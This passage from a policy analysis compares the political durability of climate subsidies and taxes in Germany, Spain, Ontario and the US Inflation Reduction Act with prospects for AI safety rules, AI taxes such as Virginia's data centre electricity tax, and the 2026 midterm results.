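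Germany has since revised the subsidy several times without changing existing contracts. From 2014 it moved larger projects to auctions, in which developers bid for the lowest support they will accept, and kept the fixed tariff for small rooftop systems. In 2020 parliament abolished the 52-gigawatt limit shortly before installations would have reached it. In 2022 the government removed the surcharge from electricity bills and paid for the scheme from the federal budget instead. That hid the cost from consumers, but the scheme now competes with schools and defence for money.

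Under a 2025 German law, most new solar systems earn no subsidy when wholesale prices are negative. The same year, the economy minister, Katherina Reiche, argued that new rooftop systems no longer needed a tariff, but said existing owners would keep theirs.

### Spain and Ontario

Spain's defenders lost much more. Generous tariffs set in 2007 attracted about 2.7 gigawatts of solar power in 2008 alone, several times what the government had planned. Successive governments had also held electricity prices below cost, and the resulting debt to the utilities grew to more than €20 billion. In 2010 a Socialist government limited the hours per year for which solar plants could collect the tariff. In 2013 a conservative government abolished the tariff for existing plants and replaced it with payments meant to give a standard plant a "reasonable return" of about 7.4% before tax.

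Tens of thousands of small savers had borrowed to buy shares in solar parks. They formed associations, protested and sued, as the theory would predict, but the Spanish courts upheld the cuts. Spain also elects its parliament by proportional representation, so that system doesn't guarantee protection either. According to May and Chiappinelli, the Czech Republic, Greece, Poland, Italy and Romania also cut renewable support retrospectively between 2010 and 2017.

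Foreign investors often have less constitutional protection than domestic investors, but an investment treaty may let them take a government to an international tribunal, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. Foreign investors brought around 50 claims against Spain, most under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects cross-border energy investment. Tribunals have awarded them well over €1 billion in total. Spain has resisted paying nearly all of it, and some claimants have tried to seize Spanish property abroad to collect. The European Commission ruled in 2025 that paying one of the awards would be illegal state aid. The treaty made it more expensive for Spain to break its promise, but it did not bring the tariffs back.

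Ontario began paying feed-in tariffs in 2009, with 20-year contracts and rates of up to 80 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for small rooftop systems. The governing Liberals lost votes near wind turbines and were voted out in 2018. Within weeks, Doug Ford's Conservative government cancelled 758 renewable energy contracts, which it said would save customers C$790 million. None of those projects had reached the main stages of development. The government also passed a law to stop a wind farm that was already under construction, and limited the compensation its owner could claim. The province later disclosed that the cancellations had cost it C$231 million.

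Ford had campaigned against the whole policy, but his government found it easier to hide the cost of the existing contracts than to break them. It kept paying for the panels and turbines already running, and from 2021 it moved most of the cost from electricity bills to the provincial budget, a year and a half before Germany did the same.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), which Joe Biden signed in August 2022, relied on this theory more openly than any earlier climate law. Green industrial policy uses public money or tax credits to build domestic clean-energy industries, and the IRA created or expanded 20 such credits. Most voters faced no new cost. Companies built many of the factories in Republican areas, where land was available and states competed for them. By May 2025 companies had announced $642 billion of clean energy investment in Republican-held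 congressional districts and $187 billion in Democratic ones, according to The New Republic's *The Quick and Shameful Death of Biden's Biggest Policy*.

In July 2025 a Republican Congress cut back the law anyway, in a budget act called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The changes in the table below come from the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025).

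| Credit | What the July 2025 law did | Main defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept | Owners of nuclear plants |
| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that firms reuse | Oil companies, ethanol producers |
| Clean fuels | Extended from 2027 to 2029 | Corn and soybean growers, refiners |
| Wind and solar farms begun before 2025 | Left alone | Their owners and lenders |
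| New nuclear, geothermal and other zero-emission plants | Kept into the early 2030s | Utilities, nuclear and geothermal developers |
| Making solar, battery and wind parts | Kept for solar and batteries; ends after 2027 for wind | Manufacturers, Republicans from states with factories |
| Hydrogen | Construction must begin before 2028, not 2033 | Oil, gas and hydrogen companies |
| New wind and solar farms | Construction had to begin by 4 July 2026, or the plant must run by the end of 2027 | Developers, a few Republican senators |
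| Electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 | Carmakers |
| Home solar, heat pumps and insulation | Ended at the end of 2025 | Installers |

Congress's tax estimators expected repealing the three electric vehicle credits to save about $190 billion by 2034, and ending the two main household energy credits to save another $99 billion. The credit for making parts lost roughly half its value. The nuclear credit lost nothing, and the law will spend about $11 billion more on carbon capture by 2033 and nearly $26 billion more on clean fuels by 2034. So Congress cut support most for car buyers and homeowners, and gave oil companies and farmers more than Biden had.

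The Trump administration also targeted money that Congress had already handed out. The IRA's Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund had placed $20 billion in accounts at Citibank for non-profit groups that finance clean energy projects. According to The New Republic, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the FBI asked the bank to freeze the accounts, alleging fraud. A Justice Department investigation found no evidence of a crime, and the EPA then cancelled one large grant, saying its priorities had changed. By contrast, a $10 billion credit for building factories survived almost intact because the government had awarded all of it to particular companies by January 2025.

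### Did the investments win votes?

The IRA's designers also hoped that grateful voters would defend it. The political scientist Parrish Bergquist, working with Michael Shepherd, compared voters in counties that received clean energy factories under Biden with voters in similar counties that did not. They report in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?* that they found no sign that the factories helped Kamala Harris in the 2024 election.

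Other researchers mostly agree. *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth* (2026) covers presidential, congressional and gubernatorial races and finds no consistent electoral reward or punishment. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, found that Harris gained in counties with federally backed projects, but by far too little to change the result. Pike estimates a shift of 2–3 points towards the Democrats in places hurt by both foreign competition and the decline of fossil fuels, and no effect elsewhere. That shift may be real, but it needs a second test because it appears only in a subgroup.

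The IRA at least seems to have avoided a backlash like the one over Ontario's wind turbines, but politicians have no electoral reason to keep a policy that voters neither reward nor punish.

Voters had trouble connecting the factories with the law. In three 2024 surveys with more than 5,000 respondents combined, people who lived near a clean energy project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit Biden. *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns* (Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley 2026) traces this to what politicians and companies told the public. Governors claimed credit more often than the White House did, and company executives spread their thanks widely. Among respondents, 49% thought their governor was at least partly responsible and 41% thought Biden was (DeSmith, *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*).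 Biden may have kept quiet on purpose. In a Heatmap podcast, Gazmararian discussed the trade-off between claiming credit for a policy and making it last, since Republicans would find it harder to protect a law that everyone calls Biden's.

Bergquist and Shepherd also interviewed people around two Ford battery plants. The one near Marshall, Michigan, was expected to employ 1,700 people, and the one in Hardin County, Kentucky, 5,000, or one for every 22 residents. Local leaders were enthusiastic about the jobs but credited the state governments, which had bought land and paid incentives. They thought Ford had spent too much to pull out, so they saw little danger in the repeal of federal credits. Only the leaders of the building trades' unions clearly saw the link with federal policy, and one of them struggled to convince his members that Trump would undo that policy.

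The plants' future workers could not defend the law because many had not yet been hired or did not yet live in the area, while the residents who disliked the plant were already there. In August 2024, three challengers who opposed the Michigan project won seats on the Marshall Township board by wide margins. In December 2025, Ford announced that it would move both plants away from electric vehicle batteries and lay off many of the Kentucky workers, which the local leaders had thought would not happen.

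Some supporters of the IRA think it needed more time. In *Laying Green Groundwork*, Driscoll (2025) argues that the law could have built a constituency large enough to accept a carbon price if it had lasted. Factories do take years to build, and by August 2024 companies had delayed or paused 40% of the largest manufacturing projects announced in the law's first year. Bergquist and Shepherd are sceptical, because both states had courted carmakers for decades and Ford announced the Kentucky plant in 2021, before the law existed. An earlier IRA would not have opened these two plants any sooner, though it might have sped up projects that depended more heavily on the credits.

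### Why some credits survived

The IRA subsidies that survived had the backing of oil companies, corn growers and nuclear utilities, which had influenced American energy law for decades before the IRA passed in 2022. The farm lobby had already saved the ethanol mandate from Trump once. Their success confirms what few people doubted, that organised industries can protect a subsidy, but it doesn't show that a subsidy can create such an industry from nothing within three years.

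The credit for making solar and battery parts is better evidence for Meckling's theory. Many of the factories claiming the credit opened or expanded after 2022, and Driscoll points out that the 2025 law strengthened support for some solar components. These companies had factories and workers that a member of Congress could visit. Republicans also wanted to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, so a factory credit fitted their programme in a way that a wind farm credit didn't.

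Households had received more money than most of these firms but had less reason to fight. In 2023 about 488,000 people claimed the credit for a new electric car, worth $6,709 on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. Once they had the money, repeal cost them nothing. Repeal hurt people who would have bought an electric car in 2026 or 2027, who had no association to represent them and often didn't know they were losing anything. A German rooftop solar owner with a 20-year contract, by contrast, has payments to defend throughout that time. Britain's would-be solar owners and Ontario's planned wind farms were in much the same position as future American car buyers.

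Unbuilt wind and solar farms fell in between. Their developers were existing companies with lobbyists, but the jobs at these farms were only forecasts. Congress left the credits unchanged for projects begun before 2025 and gave later ones a short deadline.

In the final vote, party loyalty outweighed local benefits. In 2024, 18 House Republicans wrote to the Speaker asking him to keep some of the credits, while supporting the repeal of others. The New Republic reports that all of them who were still in Congress in July 2025 voted for the bill. A Republican in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a battery company, and defending Biden's best-known law could easily have attracted a challenger.

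But these members never voted on the credits alone. The same bill extended the 2017 tax cuts, which would otherwise have expired within months, so a vote to save a factory credit would also have been a vote to raise most people's taxes. Abolishing a tax credit also saves the government money, whereas abolishing Sweden's carbon tax would lose it revenue, and the savings from the IRA paid for part of the tax cuts. The German states, by contrast, voted in 2012 on a bill that covered little besides solar tariffs, and several broke with their party.

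Republicans who wanted to protect a credit therefore had to do so while the bill was being drafted. Senators Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa, where wind turbines generate more than half of the electricity, joined Lisa Murkowski of Alaska in pressing for gentler treatment of wind and solar. The final text gave developers a year to begin construction and dropped a proposed new tax on their projects. Three days after signing the bill, Trump ordered the Treasury to enforce the cut-off strictly, as EY (2025) reports. The Treasury then required most developers to start physical work in time to qualify. For years, they had been able to qualify by spending 5% of a project's cost instead.

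The administration also stopped issuing permits for wind farms. The courts have mostly sided with developers, but some developers abandoned their projects while waiting for rulings. Mother Jones' *The United States Sacrificed $35 Billion in Clean Energy Projects Last Year* (2026) reports that the country lost a total of $35 billion in clean energy projects in 2025.

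## How far does the climate record carry over to AI?

The climate evidence comes from policies on petrol, cars, rooftop solar and battery plants, which have little to do with AI. The findings about companies carry over best, because AI developers have the same reasons as carmakers to fight a rule that costs them money and to defend one they have already paid to meet. The findings about voters carry over less well, because voters turned against climate policy when it raised their bills, whereas most Americans now say they want stricter AI rules and few have knowingly paid anything for one. Until that changes, an AI safety rule is probably more likely to be quietly weakened than to be undone by a backlash at the polls.

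### What the published comparisons cover

Writers who compare the two fields mostly ask which climate policies AI governance should copy, and seldom whether the copies would last.

Besides catastrophic risk and a wealth fund, the Resources essay on four lessons covers local opposition and job losses. Communities tend to support coal, oil and gas production because it brings well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and revenue for schools. The essay suggests that data centre developers could win support in a similar way. It cites a large solar project in Indiana that met strong opposition at first and now provides millions of dollars in property taxes and land-lease payments. It also recommends wage insurance and job training for workers displaced by AI, predicting that mass unemployment would help candidates who run against AI.

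The essay presents the federal government's failure to adopt a carbon price as regrettable, but it doesn't discuss how the climate policies that governments did adopt fared. Their record makes the essay's advice on local benefits look optimistic. Opponents of Ford's battery plant in Michigan won local elections despite the promised jobs, and a data centre, once running, employs far fewer people than a battery plant.

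Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a version of cap-and-trade. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer:

permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

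Suppose two developers each use 100 units of compute. One has strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs 80 permits. The other has a multiplier of 1.5, so it needs 150. At $1 million a permit, the second developer would save $70 million by matching the first's safeguards.

Christoph accepts that compute is only a stand-in for harm and that developers might split up training runs to stay below the threshold. He doesn't ask whether the system would survive a hostile government. Canada's industrial carbon price is some evidence that it could, because firms that held credits had a reason to defend it. But the EU carbon market, which is his model, took about a decade to put much pressure on emissions, and Christoph thinks AI governance has a window of only two to three years.

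In *Governing the unprecedented*, Josephine Schwab argues that climate policy shows what goes wrong when governments wait until harm is undeniable, and that they have even less time with AI. She prefers the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which governments negotiated within two years to protect the ozone layer. Her essay is about getting governments to act early, so it also leaves open whether later governments would keep the policy.

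### A few firms instead of millions of drivers

The ozone treaty may be a better precedent for AI than a carbon tax, for a reason Schwab doesn't give. A few chemical companies made most of the substances the treaty restricted. DuPont, the largest, publicly backed international limits in 1986, when it was developing substitutes to sell. Households hardly noticed the change in their refrigerators and spray cans. Unlike the Paris climate agreement, the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. It has lasted through almost four decades of elections.

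Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no equivalent of a substitute chemical. A company that has to delay a model can't sell a safer product that does the same job, unless safety research provides one.

Regulating a few firms doesn't protect a policy if they pass on a cost that voters notice, as Australia's power companies did. Testing a frontier model probably costs much less than training it, so a testing rule might barely affect what users pay. A rule that kept a model off the market for six months would cost the developer far more, and users would notice it more.

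### Faster harm and stronger rivalry

If serious AI harms arrive within years, a government could see the benefit of its own safety rule before it leaves office. It would then be less tempted to renege than governments are on climate policy. But fast change also leaves less time for a rule to gain defenders. German solar owners had about a decade to organise before the 2012 fight over tariffs, while the Inflation Reduction Act's beneficiaries had three years.

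Fast-moving harm may also make support for AI rules less stable. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compare AI with nuclear power, where public views on regulation have responded strongly to perceived risks and major events. A serious accident could make a safety rule very hard to repeal for a while. Several years without one might make repeal easier, even if the rule had prevented accidents.

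Rivalry between countries matters in both fields. Firms have long argued that a carbon price sends business abroad, and opponents of AI rules warn that China will take the lead. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that rivalry is worse in AI. Countries find it easier to cooperate on climate change as the damage becomes visible, but the damage from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most human intellectual work, might become visible too late. The first country to build it might also gain more than any country ever gained by polluting. If this is right, opponents of a national AI safety rule will be able to argue every year that it helps foreign rivals.

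*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, is more hopeful. Many campaigners saw China as a wrecker after the failed Copenhagen summit of 2009, yet China now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined. But China had commercial reasons to build solar factories, and it is less clear why it would want to limit its own AI developers. The example is a reason to be cautious about both hopeful and pessimistic predictions of a rival's behaviour.

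American voters seem less worried about the AI race with China than their politicians are. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even when the question suggested that the United States might lose its lead as a result.

### What people want, and what they would pay

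In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran the broadest test of what people want from AI regulation, surveying 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

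Respondents chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and other proposals 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. Respondents preferred safety-first proposals in all seven countries, although the gap in China wasn't statistically significant. Those with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. If officials and executives share their views, an AI rule may face more pressure from the people who run institutions than from the public.

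Neither left-right ideology nor trust in government predicted support for regulating AI. By contrast, trust in politicians influenced Europeans' views on carbon taxes, and party loyalty influenced Canadians' views.

Other evidence suggests that politics does matter somewhat. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews research in which ideology and trust in institutions influence whether people see regulation as protective or burdensome. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said there was too little AI regulation. The 22-point gap is large, but most Republicans still held this view. A left-right average across seven countries could easily miss a party gap in one of them.

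More importantly, Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment did not test taxes, subsidies or liability, and it attached no price to any proposal. Respondents gave up some "innovation", a more abstract loss than a higher bill. The experiment therefore can't show whether support would fall once people expected to pay, as support for carbon taxes did.

Some American surveys come closer to testing this:

- The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters the case against regulation before asking them to choose. They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, and hearing a counterargument is easier than paying a cost.
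- Fathom, an organisation that works on AI governance, asked 2,036 people about trade-offs such as more liability risk for companies and higher costs for taxpayers. People wanted guardrails but resisted key trade-offs, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).
- Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) let 1,000 people tick every measure they would ask for. A tax on AI companies and data centres, paid out to everyone as a dividend, came first with 40%. Free retraining got 37%, an end to data centre tax breaks 36% and a ban on AI 18%. The list had no safety standards or liability, so it can't rank all four instruments.

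The Fathom result is the most worrying for anyone who expects AI rules to avoid what happened to the carbon charge, because only its question mentioned costs to taxpayers. The Verasight result looks like the reverse of the climate surveys. The progressive polling group Data for Progress also found 74% support for taxing AI companies to pay for job training. But these questions name companies as the payer, so respondents can picture the benefit without a cost to themselves. If companies passed the tax on through subscription prices, it would begin to resemble the carbon charge.

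Many people would notice such a price rise. Harbath reports in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. Using AI seems to reduce support for regulation only slightly. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users and 71% of non-users said there was too little regulation, and the gap was about the same a few months earlier. However, these users had not yet lost anything because of a rule, and Canadian support for the carbon charge also held up until petrol became expensive.

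### Anger at the industry

Politicians who attacked carbon taxes could present themselves as defending ordinary people against the government. That is harder with an AI rule when voters distrust tech companies more than the government. In a June 2026 Fox News poll, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52% of voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% said big government. In 2019, 35% said Big Tech and 58% said big government.

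Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) predicted that public anger over privacy breaches, bias and security failures would reverse many of the AI industry's gains in Washington. The anger did come, but by the midterm elections of 3 November 2026 its most visible target was data centres.

Voters considered 41 local measures on data centres in ten states that day, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against data centres in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes this count from Ballotpedia and CNBC, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) gives the same totals. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the next morning, gives a lower figure of "over 30". That figure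 was early, and it counts only restrictions that passed, whereas in some places, including Nevada and New Jersey, voters went against data centres by rejecting a proposal that favoured them.

In Piqua, Ohio, residents also recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data centre for Meta. The recall is the closest AI parallel to the backlash near Ontario's wind turbines, except that Piqua's residents wanted more regulation and helped to get it. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its data centre ban into the city charter, which is usually harder to change than an ordinary local law.

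These votes are weak evidence about support for rules on AI models. The complaints Trapnell lists are about water and electricity demand, land use, noise and pressure on the grid. Once a town has banned data centres, its residents have dealt with those complaints and have no particular reason to notice if regulators stop enforcing a testing rule for frontier models. So anger about data centres may deter politicians from openly repealing AI rules without creating a group that reliably defends them. Like AI rules, fuel economy standards never provoked mass protests, yet Congress set the fines for violating them to zero.

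### Did AI decide the midterms?

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and gained at least seven Senate seats. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who had campaigned against the data centre build-out. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost even though he had ordered a halt to data centre permits in September.

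In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters could name several major factors, and more of them named others, including corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Hashim, who edits the AI policy publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, agrees that AI was rarely the headline issue. The exit poll can't show whether anyone switched parties over AI, whereas the studies of Milan and the Dutch energy tax measured such switching over climate policy.

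Hashim still expects the result to change AI policy, and predicts that a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing will pass early in 2027. Researchers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, see it differently. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, treats AI's role in the campaign, the ballot questions, and the effect on existing policy debates as separate matters. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill has to get past a president who prefers light regulation and can veto it, and sees this as an opening for light-touch rules.

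Londono's point about the veto is hard to dismiss, because overriding one takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even on Hashim's early projection of up to 261 Democratic representatives and 56 senators, Democrats would need 29 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A strong bill therefore needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes against him. The same veto points would partly protect a law once it passed, but Congress could still remove its penalties and funding through a budget bill.

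### The industry's money

AI companies and investors spent $79 million through political committees on 68 House and Senate races, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Their money went to opposing sides. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

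The camps fought hardest in a June primary in New York over Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Leading the Future's spending may have helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, was another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation.

Leading the Future then largely avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's main exception was South Carolina, where linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

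Tomorrow Together, a Democratic committee that favours regulation, won all six races in which it spent money. They included Ohio and Kansas, where it had bought $2.5 million of advertisements against Republican senators (Gold 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). But most Republicans in close races lost that year, including most of those whom either AI network supported, so the six wins are weak evidence that the committee's money or message worked.

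The split in the industry is more informative than the win rates. Carmakers divided similarly over California's rules in 2019. An AI developer that already tests its models thoroughly has a reason to want its rivals to do the same. Its support for required testing could fade, as the carmakers' support for California's rules did, if safety tests become more expensive or delay releases.

### Which findings transfer?

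| Climate finding | Transfers to AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that have paid to comply defend a rule, and others fight it | Well | A few large developers would bear the cost, and they already back opposing camps |
| Governments weaken technical rules with little public notice | Well | Voters are watching data centres more closely than model testing |
| Neighbours punish politicians who back an unwanted project | Well for data centres, poorly for model rules | Local anger favours restrictions, but on water, power and noise |
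| Voters punish visible costs that nobody compensates | Partly | More than half of voters use AI weekly, but few have knowingly paid for an AI rule |
| People defend payments they already receive | Partly | It could apply to a dividend or grants, but a safety rule pays nobody |
| Taxes are less popular than rules | Poorly so far | Polls favour taxing AI companies, though they don't mention higher prices |
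| A weak policy can survive for years and tighten later | Poorly | AI models may change too much before the policy has any force |

The judgement on visible costs is the most likely of these to change. If a rule made a popular assistant more expensive, or kept a new version out of one country while its neighbours had it, researchers could compare the people who lost out with similar people elsewhere, as they did with the owners of banned cars in Milan.

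## Could a tax on AI last?

A tax on AI could plausibly outlast Canada's carbon charge, because a few companies would pay it and most users would hardly notice the cost. But the taxes that look most durable would do little to make AI safer. The first American test is in Virginia, which in July 2026 began taxing data centres for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. The tax will lapse after two years unless the state renews it.

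### What governments could tax

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a water fee for data centres to a levy on robotaxis. Most of the debate concerns five kinds of tax, none of which aims mainly at safety.

| Tax | What it charges for | Main aim | Weakness as a safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Computing time, rented or in-house | Efficiency, revenue | Treats careful and careless developers alike |
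| Token tax | Text that models process for customers | Revenue, help for displaced workers | Misses training and internal use |
| Data centre electricity tax | Kilowatt-hours | Revenue, relief on power bills | Also covers ordinary cloud services |
| Excess profits tax | Profits above a normal return | Sharing AI's gains | Misses developers that lose money |
| Share tax | Company stock, paid into a public fund | Sharing AI's gains, public control | Depends on how the fund votes |

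*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI, which are to discourage harmful activity, to spread AI's gains and costs more evenly, and to pay for oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm has to fall on something close to the harm, but a tax meant to raise money can fall on whatever is easiest to measure. Electricity appeals to legislators because utilities already meter it.

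A tax on token sales would miss a company that trained a dangerous model and used it only internally. A tax on rented compute would reach training, but it would encourage large developers to build their own data centres, so the tax would have to cover in-house computing too.

### Why these taxes track catastrophic risk so weakly

Every tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount, so a government can charge by the tonne. AI has no equivalent unit. Two models trained with the same compute can carry very different risks, depending on what they can do and how well their developers have safeguarded them.

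The right rate is just as hard to find. In economic theory, a corrective tax should equal the harm the activity does to other people. Suppose a new model might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance is one in a million, the tax should be $10 million, and if it is one in ten thousand, the tax should be $1 billion. Nobody can reliably tell those two cases apart. Faivre and Cen describe the probability and expected harm of such events as "inherently speculative".

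A developer can also pay the tax and carry on as before, which matters more when the harm is irreversible than it does for electricity. Faivre and Cen suggest lower taxes for companies whose models do well on safety benchmarks, but warn that companies might learn to pass the tests without reducing the risk.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes a charge that, unlike the five taxes above, depends on whether a model causes safety problems. A developer would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model had caused none after a set period. But a disaster could cost far more than the deposit or happen after the refund, and the developer would have a reason to hide incidents until it got the money back.

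An AI tax might do more for safety through the work it funds. According to Faivre and Cen, Congress provided at most $10 million in 2026 funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI models. Virginia expects to collect sixty times as much from data centres each year. Tobacco companies already pay fees that fund their regulation by the US Food and Drug Administration. A similar fee on AI developers would spare a regulator the annual fight over its budget, although Congress could still abolish the fee.

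### Virginia's electricity tax

The *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* section of Virginia's budget bill (2026) charges operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028, even for power they generate themselves. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators. Uptime Institute (2026) calculates that a data centre running at 90% of its 100-megawatt maximum load would owe about $8.7 million a year before any refund.

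The cap means that the effective tax rate can fall as the industry grows, without legislators voting to lower it. Data centres reach the $600 million cap when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If they used twice as much, they would still pay $600 million in total, and the effective rate would fall to about 0.55 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Virginia's data centre tax was a compromise among Democrats, who controlled both chambers and the governorship. *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* (Aton, 2026) reports that the state Senate first tried to end a sales tax exemption for data centre equipment. The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion a year. House Democrats and Governor Abigail Spanberger objected that ending it would amount to breaking a contract. The dispute lasted months and threatened the state's first government shutdown. The industry kept its exemption and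 accepted a tax worth less than a third as much.

The data centre industry had long defended its tax breaks by threatening to build elsewhere. That threat became less convincing once other states began to consider restrictions. The tax breaks were also unpopular, with 56% of Virginians opposing them in a poll reported by Virginia Business.

The tax is fragile because it will expire unless its supporters assemble a majority to keep it. Normally a tax stays in place until its opponents assemble a majority to remove it. Virginia elects its whole legislature in November 2027, so the members chosen then will decide whether to keep the tax. *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* (Andrews, 2026) reports that state senators have vowed to keep fighting the exemption, so the new legislature might replace the tax with something stronger.

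People who benefit from the revenue could help defend the tax. The same budget provides $150 million to lower health insurance premiums for up to 200,000 people, according to the Virginia Governor's Office. In *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, Yancey (2026) points out that this could give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centres built. The cap limits that stake, because once collections reach $600 million, another data centre adds nothing to what the state keeps from this tax. Because the money goes into the general fund, few of the 200,000 are likely to know that the tax helps pay for their discount. Washington State's voters, by contrast, read on the ballot what repealing the carbon price would cost them.

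### Proposals in Congress

Congress had enacted none of the main federal proposals by December 2026. Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders made the most radical proposal, a one-time tax, payable in stock, that would give the public half of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A seven-member board would hold the shares and could vote them to block decisions that threaten jobs or public safety. Critics told The Center Square that the tax would drive AI companies abroad, although the bill includes rules against moving offshore to avoid it.

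A share tax would be unusually hard to undo. Once companies had handed over the stock, repealing the tax would return nothing to them unless Congress also gave the shares back. Companies that had already paid would also want growing rivals to pay. The main difficulty would be passing the tax, because few laws could impose a more concentrated cost than the loss of half a company.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona takes a milder approach. His 2025 plan, set out in *Kelly Releases AI for America*, called for an AI Horizon Fund that leading AI companies would pay into. A year later he proposed legislation that, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), is meant to use tech profits to address job losses. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI* noted that the original plan shifted away from strong regulation of AI models towards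 redistribution.

Other Democrats and their allies have proposed taxes on tokens and on the energy that data centres use, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes one such bill, which would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment.

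AI companies have also proposed ways to share the gains from AI. Roll Call reports that OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund to give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. President Trump has also talked of giving the public "pieces" of AI companies. These are still only suggestions, and the companies' versions would not slow AI development. A higher capital gains tax would also fall on investors in every other industry.

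### What would a token tax add to a bill?

Suppose Congress taxed tokens at $1 per million and AI companies passed on the whole cost. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 20 messages a day would use 450,000 tokens a month, based on the average of 750 tokens that Bornstein and Bedi cite for a message and its reply. The tax would add 45 cents to the monthly bill.

Now take a software firm with 50 engineers. Each engineer's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, use 10 million tokens a day, 20 working days a month. The firm therefore uses 10 billion tokens a month. If it pays an average of $2 per million, its monthly bill is $20,000, and the tax adds another $10,000.

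| Monthly cost | Subscriber | Software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Bill before tax | $20 | $20,000 |
| Token tax, $1 per million | $0.45 | $10,000 |
| Sales tax, 5% of the price | $1 | $1,000 |
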